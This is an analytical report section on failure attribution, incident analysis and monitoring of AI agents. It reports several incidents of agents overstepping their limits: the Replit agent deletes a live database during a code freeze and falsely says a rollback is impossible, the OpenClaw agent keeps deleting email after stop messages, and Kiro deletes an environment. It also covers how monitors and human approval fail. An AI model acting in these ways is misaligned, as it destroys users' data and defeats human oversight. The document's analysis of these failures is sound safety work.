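*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the highest published score for steps. Its method graphs which steps used which earlier results, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each problem started and spread. In one run, a web-surfing agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, an assistant compared it with another ranking at step 16, and the team of agents reported five shared films at step 19 instead of the correct six. The retrieved table included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, so the method attributed the error to the assistant's comparison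 rather than the search.

With GLM-5.2, this method found the right step in 52.7% of all 184 runs and the right agent in 72.3%. The same model found the right step in only 17.9% of runs when it read the whole log at once. Opus 5's results average about 46% when weighted by the size of the two groups, so a strong model with a plain prompt comes fairly close to the method's 52.7%.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose failures come from injected errors. These may be easier to spot than natural errors, and their labels are certainly less ambiguous. GLM-5.2, given the whole log, found the right step in 69.7% of runs. Deng and colleagues' method found it in 80.3% but named the right type of error in only 41.0%.

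### Failures without a single cause

Human experts don't agree on the failing step either. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered responsible in 289 failed runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. If one expert expects the agents to search the web first and another would accept a program that computes the answer, they will blame different steps, and both can defend their choice. Annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark with complete logs, agreed more on which agent was at fault than on which step, with scores of 0.72 and 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as Cohen's κ.

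In and colleagues conclude that models looked incompetent mainly because benchmarks accept only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered the experts' different views well. Their conclusion has some merit, although allowing several guesses and accepting several answers both make a match more likely. Single-answer scoring also can't fully explain the early results. GPT-4o did worse on Magentic-One runs than the rule that always names the last step, yet later models scored three or four times as high against the same single labels.

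A high score can be just as misleading. For τ-bench failures in which the agent gave up, Naagarajan and Streif used the point where it gave up as the correct label. A rule that always names the last step was then right in 67% to 96% of runs for three of their groups. They recommend reporting how far a method's score exceeds that of the best such rule. Several published methods still clearly outperform these rules on Who&When.

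### Labels that hide the cause

Many teams sort failures by type instead of by step. "Incorrect verification" is a common label for runs in which an agent approved something it should have rejected. Wang and colleagues applied it to 44 of their 95 failed runs and then traced where each run had first gone wrong. They found five kinds of origin:

| Origin of the failure | Runs | What a better check would have had to examine |
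|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The actual state of the files or pages |
| Invented fact or result | 16 | The source of the claim |
| Garbled handoff between agents | 6 | Whether this was the user's task |
| Misread or dropped observation | 4 | The original observation |
| Defective instructions | 2 | The instructions themselves |

An engineer who responded to the label by adding another verifier could leave most of these failures in place. A verifier that checks calculations, for instance, would approve a correct calculation from an invented figure. (The last column is partly an inference from the origins, and a language model assigned both the labels and the origins.)

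Wang and colleagues also found a cause of failure that can't be labelled with an agent and a step. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the orchestrator crashed. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The benchmark's labels attribute 4 of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the web surfer. Wang and colleagues found the crashes through a text search of all 184 logs, so the finding doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The search found no such crash in the 126 runs by generated teams.

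The 21 labels may well be right that the web surfer made a serious mistake before the crash. But Who&When defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have led to success. The mistake meets that definition only if a better web search would have let the run finish sooner or avoid the request that triggered the filter. A judge can therefore score a point for blaming the web surfer while missing the event that ended the run, and an engineer who trusted the label would improve the search tool and see the crash again.

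### Agents and human staff

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives a common argument for calling agents opaque. A conventional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently.

People don't throw exceptions either. An employee who sends a question to the wrong colleague may leave behind only an email and perhaps a vague memory. A harness can save every instruction, action and result, and engineers can restart the agent from any saved step as often as they like, which they can't do with an employee. This reply doesn't rest on a measured comparison, but it is persuasive about *what happened*. For example, a simple text search found the content-filter crashes, which nobody had noticed in the published labels.

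The argument is less persuasive about *why* an agent made a decision. A manager can question people about their motives, compare their answers with what colleagues remember and hold them to those answers later, even though people also misjudge their own motives. An agent's later explanation adds little to its log. The argument also depends on the fuller record existing. Zheng and colleagues note that complete logs can substantially improve attribution, which implies that many logs lack something useful, and customers of commercial models generally have no access to the activations.

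### Length, autonomy and the model itself

Longer logs are harder to diagnose. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the Magentic-One runs by length, accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell to nearly zero for runs of 93 to 130 steps. Part of that decline is expected, because a random guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right with 10 steps and a 1 in 100 chance with 100. But accuracy at identifying the responsible agent also fell, even though the number of agents stayed the same. Length itself therefore seems to make diagnosis harder, unless the longer runs also had more complicated failures.

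These studies did not vary human checks while keeping log length constant, so they cannot separate the effect of autonomy from that of length. There are reasons to expect autonomy to have some effect. An approval at step 50 leaves a record of what a person knew and accepted at that point, and it splits the search for a cause into two shorter ones. Wider permissions let an agent change systems whose records the harness doesn't keep. Good logging could offset much of this, so an autonomous agent with linked records may be easier to diagnose than a closely supervised one with poor records.

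Opacity can also increase when neither length nor autonomy does. The Stack quotes OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra, which reports lower monitorability than for GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths", so longer reasoning is unlikely to account for the decline. Astra also uses *looped Transformers*, a design that lets a model run its data through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation without writing any of it down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about the effect on Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models reason in a form that people can't read at all.

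## Incidents and oversight in deployed systems

Deployed agents can make the same kinds of mistakes as agents in benchmarks, but with a company's database or a person's email at stake instead of some computing time. Three accidents are documented well enough to reconstruct, at least in part, from trigger to repair. Only one, in which an agent kept deleting email, is clearly a cascade. In the other two, an agent with broad permissions took a single drastic action.

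### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building a product with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything, and had told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent still deleted the product's live database.

The trigger is uncertain. When Lemkin asked for a reason, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware, but a model's later explanation of its actions is poor evidence of their cause. The missed check is easier to identify. Lemkin's instructions were only text in the agent's context, and an agent working on the development version could reach the production data.

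The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, rollbacks covered database changes, and in a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin confirmed that the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data, and the cascade would have included a human decision based on the agent's false claim.

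Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several fixes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a planning-only mode that keeps the agent away from live code (Fortune, 2025). All of them limit the damage from a mistake, regardless of the model's output.

### The email agent

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a practice inbox. It worked well for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026, she gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to".

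According to Yue, whom Willison quotes, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary omitted her instruction to wait. If she is right, this was a true cascade, because that one omission made each deletion wrong, even though each was consistent with the agent's remaining context. Her explanation fits the experiment by Salle and colleagues, in which summaries omitted more than a third of users' instructions about what to leave alone.

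Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 PM, starting with a question about what the agent was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it and end the program.

The lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued, because Yue sent the stop messages after the deletions had started. It is unclear from the screenshots alone whether the harness delivered those messages too late or the model disregarded them. Either way, Yue's safeguards depended on the model reading and obeying her messages. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses the case to distinguish an instruction in ordinary language from a limit that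 software enforces. A harness that refused every delete command until Yue pressed a button would have blocked the deletions even after the agent lost her instruction.

### The AWS outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a service interruption in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, attributed it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* relays the newspaper's account that engineers let the agent resolve an issue and a 13-hour interruption followed. The agent had reportedly decided to "delete and re-create the environment" it was working on (CRN, *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

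Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the incident briefly disrupted one service, a tool for analysing cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting. But the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to the company's statement in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

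Amazon argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made this error but objects that an agent made it in this case. The two positions are compatible. In dependable computing terms, the excessive permission was a dormant fault, and the decision to delete the environment activated it. Correcting the role would prevent the same permission from causing another deletion, but one outage isn't enough evidence to tell whether agents choose deletion more often than engineers do.

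The reported facts fit a single drastic action by an agent with wide permissions. They don't show that the agent had misread something earlier and built on that mistake, although a full log might.

### What incident reports leave out

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about how many AWS outages involved AI tools. The newspaper reported at least two, and Amazon called the claim of a second one "entirely false" (quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*). In March 2026, the newspaper reported on an internal meeting about outages at Amazon's online shop. It cited company documents that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and connected them with "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors (Fortune, 2026). Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Outsiders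 can't check either account without the company's records.

Public incident databases introduce their own errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes a permanent loss of data, although Lemkin had recovered the data. For the email case, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records hundreds of deleted messages, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The OECD labels its summaries as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database created its entry almost four months after the event, so counts of recent incidents may be too low.

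Reporting is also selective. The public knows about two of the three accidents because the people affected posted about them, and about the third because insiders spoke to a newspaper. Near misses seldom become public. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several from an internal log. In one, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. In another, an agent attempted to run database migrations, which change how a database is organised, on a production system. Anthropic attributes these cases to models taking initiative beyond what the user intended.

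The most serious gap is the missing count of runs in which nothing went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them, or 28%. This figure doesn't show whether automatic approval makes such incidents more likely, because automatic approval is also common in ordinary use. On Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users run about 20% of their sessions with full automatic approval and experienced users more than 40%. The products and periods differ, but 28% is within the range one might expect if automatic approval made no difference.

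Each of these accidents took place within one organisation or on one person's accounts. The Australian government's *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, published in August 2026, covers agents that interact across organisations, such as a company's agents and its suppliers' agents. It is a framework for analysis rather than a record of accidents, and it maps selected risks to controls and to the parties able to apply them. Someone investigating a failure between two companies would probably need logs from both, and each company would have a reason to blame the other.

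### How long agents work unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works in one *turn*, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so users' habits and the product's design probably contributed.

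Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes in its customers' 2026 records. Jellyfish sells software analytics and is independent of Anthropic, but its data also come from Claude Code. Some of the long turns were mostly waiting, including one of more than three hours in which the agent waited for an automated build. Jellyfish also reports low human involvement in 83% of the longest turns and only 9% of ordinary ones. Part of this difference follows from the definition of a turn, which ends when a human gives input.

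For cascading errors, the number of actions an agent takes matters more than how many minutes it runs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which each prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. In the check-interval model, with a 1% error rate per step and perfect checks, 5% of steps fall at or after an unrepaired error when the agent works 10 steps between checks, and 37% when it works 100. Real users catch fewer errors than a perfect check would, because their next prompt may not examine the earlier work.

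Autonomy grows with experience:

| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | about 9% |
| Actions per prompt | 5 (novices at the task) | 12 (experts at the task) |

Anthropic interprets the first two rows as showing that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. It advises regulators not to require approval of every action, because it expects such a rule to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though its data provide some support for it.

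But the interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. If experienced users' turns also contain about twice as many actions, they interrupt no more often per action than beginners do. This comparison is rough because the last row groups people by expertise at the task rather than time with the product. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if the agent stops, and Yue's agent did not stop.

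Human involvement was lower on more complex tasks. Among tool calls made through Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in the sample of nearly a million, and the study doesn't show how many of them were mistakes.

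### Approving steps and approving outcomes

By default, Claude Code asks permission before it runs commands or changes files, and users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic describes the result as *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may deserve approval.

A person can also read every request carefully and still approve a bad outcome. In the website run that Zhao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 wrote page after page into the wrong folder. A supervisor approving those steps one by one would have seen an ordinary file each time. The mistake was in an assumption from step 2, which would not have appeared in any later request. A user who approves each step separately may never get to judge the combined result.

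Permission requests often don't make clear even the immediate effect of approving them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which an uninformative request contributed to the damage. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research on permissions that showing people a prompt doesn't ensure they understand the request or weigh its consequences.

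Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, the share was still 61%. Code review may not reveal that an agent read a secret file or deleted data, since these actions may leave no trace in the code. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

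Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not compensate with other safeguards. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so it is better evidence of these patterns than of exact rates.

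### Attention and rare errors

Yan tested what people approve when they have to decide on every action. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them. Each approval request described the action in plain language.

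The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 96 (40%) of the 238 actions that went too far. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. One of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, was arguably helpful, and 88% approved it. Without that call, the approval rate is still 32%. Nobody stood to lose anything real, which may have made people more permissive.

People did not decide more strictly when they received fewer requests. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and passed on only ten requests, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group wrote standing rules in advance but chose "ask me" for 81% of them. When the assistant then asked about actions that went too far, they approved 67%. The 67% figure is less comparable because the participants' own rules determined which requests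 they saw, and some joined after random assignment had ended. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

In ordinary use, harmful requests are presumably much rarer than seven in 18. If one request in 200 is harmful, a person who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time and has little reason to change the habit. Psychologists call the resulting decline in monitoring *automation complacency*. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions. They caught far fewer of the malfunctions it missed when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, they did well under both conditions. A developer who answers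 email while a usually reliable agent works in another window also has divided attention and steady automation, the combination that led to the most misses.

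## Monitoring data and operating conditions

People who approve an agent's actions see a mistake, at best, just before the agent makes it. Monitoring software can raise an alarm earlier by checking the data the agent will read and the conditions it works in. Its *recall* is the share of real problems it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases it flags. Frequent false alarms can cause the same fatigue as frequent approval requests.

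### Rules for incoming data

The simplest checks apply a fixed rule before the agent uses the data. These example rules are invented:

| Check | Example rule | Can detect | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | A price must be a positive number below $10,000 | Missing fields, garbled responses, absurd values | Plausible wrong values |
| Freshness | Stock levels expire after an hour | Stale records | Old values saved again under a new date |
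| Agreement between sources | The order and the invoice must show the same total | Conflicts, errors in one source | Errors that one source copied from the other |
| Recorded origin | Every stored fact must link to its source | Claims without a source, sources that have changed | A source that was wrong from the start |
| Known test cases | The agent must answer the same 50 questions correctly every night | Changes in the model, tools or data that affect those answers | Anything the questions don't cover |

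Range rules would miss most of the altered numbers that Kraishan injected. For example, changing a hotel room's price from $100 to $150 still leaves it within a valid range.

A freshness limit has to suit the kind of fact, since a stock level can be out of date within minutes and a date of birth never expires. A limit of a few years would have caught the outdated population figure in *AgentCheck*. The limit has to count from the original observation, because last year's price looks fresh if an agent copies it into a new record today.

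Comparing two sources is a good way to find errors when those errors are independent. If each source is wrong in 2% of records, both are wrong in only 0.04%, and even then they would usually disagree. If one source copies the other, they contain the same errors, so comparing them reveals nothing. In the stock example, comparing the duplicate record with the original could have exposed the problem in the first week if the software had recognised that both records were for the same product.

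Recording the source of each memory helps with false ones such as "The client approved the budget". If the entry links to an email, software can confirm that the email exists and has not changed, but a person or a model still has to read it to see whether it contains an approval. The links also make errors easier to clean up, because they lead from a bad source to everything an agent derived from it.

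### Known test cases

A supplier can change a hosted model without telling its customers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including further training, a new system prompt and *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. Customers can look for such changes by sending the same prompts at regular intervals. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the resulting texts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

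*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper method, which requests a single token and records the probabilities returned with it. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. The method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for the better of two alternatives. That difference is within the margin of error, but the method costs only $0.14 a year, compared with $332. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details of the suspected changes, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't show whether a changed model is worse.

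Test prompts can miss a deterioration in an agent if they bypass part of it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. Test prompts sent through the API would have missed the problem, so a useful test has to run the whole agent, including its harness.

Intermittent faults are also hard to catch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded some of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Users began reporting problems in early August, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted taking too long to notice them. If a fault affects 1% of requests, a set of 50 test prompts has about a 40% chance of triggering it at least once.

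### The population stability index

Every record can pass its checks while the mix of records changes. Engineers call such a change over time *drift*. A standard measure of it comes from banking, where lenders use statistical models to predict which borrowers will default. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define the *population stability index* (PSI) as

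PSI = Σⱼ (*P*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) × ln(*P*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ)

where *q*ⱼ is the share of group *j* in the reference data and *P*ⱼ is its share in the live data. The two factors always have the same sign, so growth in one group can't cancel shrinkage in another.

Suppose an agent handles refund requests, grouped by time since purchase:

| Time since purchase | Reference share | Live share | Contribution to the index |
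|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 days | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.6) = 0.102 |
| 15 to 30 days | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| More than 30 days | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 |

The index is 0.24. This is a small change under a common rule of thumb that du Pisanie and colleagues cite, which treats values between 0.1 and 0.25 as small and higher values as substantial. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the threshold for a significant change at 0.2, which 0.24 exceeds.

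Both conventions ignore sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference shares are exact, the index times the number of live cases approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are groups. With three groups, chance alone produces an index of 0.24 or more in roughly 9% of samples of 20 requests, but practically never in samples of 200. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) concludes that fixed cut-offs trigger model rebuilding too often with small samples and too rarely with large ones.

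A significance test could replace the cut-offs, but in a large sample it can flag changes too small to matter. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male clients rises from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a *p*-value of 0.15%, so the change is almost certainly real, but the index is only 0.0001 and few lenders would care. How much change a company can tolerate depends on what errors would cost it, which a significance test doesn't measure.

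The index becomes infinite if a group is present in one sample and absent from the other, as happens when an agent receives a new kind of request. A common workaround is to give empty groups a tiny share, but the size of that share can determine whether there is an alarm. For example, if the new kind makes up 1% of live requests, it adds about 0.05 to the index when the assumed reference share is 0.01%, and 0.09 when it is 0.0001%.

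### Changed inputs and changed rules

In this example, the company refunds purchases up to 30 days old. The shift to 30/30/40 gives an index of 0.24 however accurately the agent applies this rule, but the effect on errors depends on its accuracy in each group. If the agent is equally accurate for recent and old purchases, the shift does not change its overall error rate, which is the sum of each group's share times the error rate in that group. If it errs on 10% of requests in the oldest group and 1% elsewhere, the shift raises the overall rate from 2.8% to 4.6%. If the group with the 10% error rate is instead the most recent one, the overall rate falls from 5.5% to 3.7%.

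Suppose the shares stay at 50/30/20, but the company shortens the refund period to 14 days. The index is zero, yet an agent that still follows the old rule will wrongly refund the 30% of requests in the middle group. No test of the requests alone can detect the policy change. Comparing the policy document with the previous day's version would detect it if somebody had updated the document.

Data can also change because of how it is measured. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats customers with several recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for marketing purposes, so every customer gains an enquiry without becoming riskier. The index registers a shift, but someone has to investigate to find out that the customers are the same.

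### Drift in text

Much of what an agent reads is free text, which has no ready-made groups. Engineers can convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. They can then test whether the embeddings of live and reference texts come from the same distribution.

Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026), in *ASK-NN*, do this by counting neighbours. They pool the two samples, find the *k* nearest neighbours of each reference point and count how many are also reference points. If the distributions are the same, the expected count is

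*k* × *n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) / (*n* − 1)

where *n*₁ is the number of reference points and *n* the total. With 100 reference texts, 100 live texts and *k* = 1, about 50 reference texts should have another reference text as their nearest neighbour. If 80 do, the live texts probably differ from the reference texts. The test was about as good as older ones at recognising machine-written text and statements that a model's sources did not support, and it ran faster than several of them on large samples.

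The mathematics assumes independent data points. Zakharov and colleagues point out that tokens in a text depend strongly on their neighbours, and the same is true of steps in an agent's run. Treating 200 steps from one run as 200 independent data points would make drift look far more certain than it is.

Updating the embedding model can also cause a false alarm, because the new version may assign different numbers to the same text, making all the data seem to have changed. Engineers therefore have to recompute the reference embeddings after every update. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) raises a related problem with safety classifiers, which are usually built on the assumption that embeddings stay the same from one model version to the next.

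Few studies evaluate these methods in realistic use. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tested its drift detector for deployed agents on only 100 artificial prompts, half of which represented failures such as fabricating results or skipping verification. Such a test can show whether a detector separates clear-cut cases, but not how many alarms it would raise in ordinary work.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes drift monitoring in an application with hundreds of millions of users. To protect their privacy, the system monitors structured descriptions of queries instead of the queries themselves. The descriptions contained some information about user satisfaction, but the researchers did not relate them to measures of quality during use. They leave that to future work, along with monitoring the documents that the model draws on, where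 an agent's drift often occurs.

### Uncertainty estimates and outcome checks

An alarm can also use an estimate of the run's chance of success, made by either the agent or a second model that scores each step. Agents often overestimate their chances, and their estimates may not fall when conditions change. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tested scores from a second model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, stopping every run whose estimated chance of success fell below 40% caught 84% of the failing runs but also ended 60% of the successful ones.

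Better calibration would not necessarily solve the problem. Scores are *calibrated* if, for example, 30% of the runs with a score of 30% succeed. Suppose an agent completes 30% of its tasks and the second model gives every run a score of 30%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but an alarm set to flag scores below 40% would flag every run, including the successful ones.

Outcome checks compare the agent's decisions with what later proved right. They measure the harm itself, but the results can be late and imprecise. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender that expects 5 of 100 new customers to default and must wait 12 months to find out. Even if 8 default, the model may be fine, because chance alone would produce 8 or more about 13% of the time. Agents often get results sooner. In the stock example, comparing the forecast of 120 with actual sales of 100 would have revealed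 the error at the end of the second week.

| Method | Result available | Detects changed inputs | Detects a changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift test on embeddings | Once enough live text has arrived, possibly before the agent acts on it | Yes, including harmless changes | Only if the text changes too |
| Uncertainty estimate | After each step | Only if the estimate falls | Only if the scoring model knows the new rule |
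| Outcome check | Hours to months later | Only if results change | Yes, if the outcome reflects the new rule |

### Repeated testing

Monitors run many checks, so even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. With 200 independent checks and nothing wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Checks of the same run usually overlap, which tends to lower that figure. An hourly test runs about 2,900 times in four months, so a 1% rate would produce about 29 false alarms at each endpoint.

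One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm among the checks. With 200 checks and an overall limit of 5%, each check gets a false-alarm rate of 0.025%. This lowers recall. If a fault shifts a normally distributed measurement by three standard deviations, a single check detects it 75% of the time at a 1% false-alarm rate but only 32% of the time at 0.025%. The correction also requires knowing the number of checks in advance, and nobody knows how many steps an agent will take.

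### Sequential tests

A *sequential test* accumulates evidence and limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it is. After each step *t*, Sadhuka and colleagues calculate

*M*ₜ = P(scores so far | the run will fail) / P(scores so far | the run will succeed)

*M* starts at 1 and rises as the scores look more like those of a failing run. Suppose a monitor gives a low score at 40% of steps in failing runs and 10% of steps in successful ones, independently at each step. Each low score then multiplies *M* by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and each normal score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If the scores are low, low, normal and low, *M* goes from 1 to 4, 16, 10.7 and 42.7.

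In a successful run, the expected value of *M* stays at 1, because 10% × 4 + 90% × ⅔ = 1. Since *M* is never negative, it can't reach 20 in more than one successful run in 20, or its average would exceed 1. The general form of this result is Ville's inequality:

P(*M*ₜ ≥ 1/α at any step of a successful run) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20, and the example crosses it at the fourth step.

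The inequality requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate *M* from past runs with known outcomes. They then take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest value *M* reached in each and use these peaks to set the threshold. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of past runs, the test will wrongly flag at most a share α of successful runs. With their split between α and δ, setting the threshold requires at least 116 successful past runs to keep α + δ at 5%, and at least 765 to keep it at 1%. With fewer runs, the test never raises an alarm.

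The guarantee assumes that the past runs used to set the threshold are independent and come from the same distribution as the live runs. A new model, a different mix of tasks or a changed tool can break that assumption, so the guarantee may fail under the unfamiliar conditions in which a monitor is most useful. The guarantee applies per run, so an agent that completes 1,000 runs successfully each day could still set off 50 false alarms daily at the 5% level. It does not limit how many failures the test misses.

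Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions, using two agents with tools and one model that reasoned step by step. False alarms stayed within the chosen limit on all six. On HotpotQA, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, the test caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly flagged 31% of successful ones. Setting a threshold on the raw scores in the same way caught only 36% of failing runs, with 12% false alarms. Accumulating the evidence helped, but few companies could accept a false-alarm rate of 31%.

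Stopping runs that are likely to fail also saves computation, but the gain over skipping problems at random can be small. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy with 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of its accuracy with the same number of tokens. The best result was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The questions were short and had checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for hours in a company's systems.

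### Gaps in official guidance

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogues the open problems people face when they monitor AI systems in use. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and 87 papers published by June 2025. It does not measure how common each problem is or recommend particular tests.

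Many of the problems concern what to compare a system with. Workshop participants asked how to set a performance baseline, how large a deviation should trigger a review and how to tell when a model has become stale. The correct answers needed to check a deployed system are often late, expensive or unavailable. One participant called measuring the uncertainty of monitoring results "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The endpoint study and the sequential test both appeared after the review's cut-off, but neither provides a baseline or a review threshold that other companies could adopt as is.

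Participants also asked how often to monitor and whether "continuous" monitoring is really continuous. In a simple case where a test runs once a day and has a 50% chance of detecting a lasting change each time, the average delay before an alarm is a day and a half. An agent that sends 1,000 messages a day would send about 1,500 during that delay. Intervening quickly reduces the harm but can distort later measurements. For example, if a company takes difficult refund requests away from the agent whenever errors rise, the error rate falls even if the agent hasn't improved.

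Monitoring records are incomplete for groups of agents. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a distributed system at the same moment. They also cite a warning that watermarks and records of where content came from are not enough to establish who is accountable for what agents do. A harness can require a source for every fact in its own memory, but it may be unable to check the source of a claim from another company's agent.

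## Monitoring the agent's run

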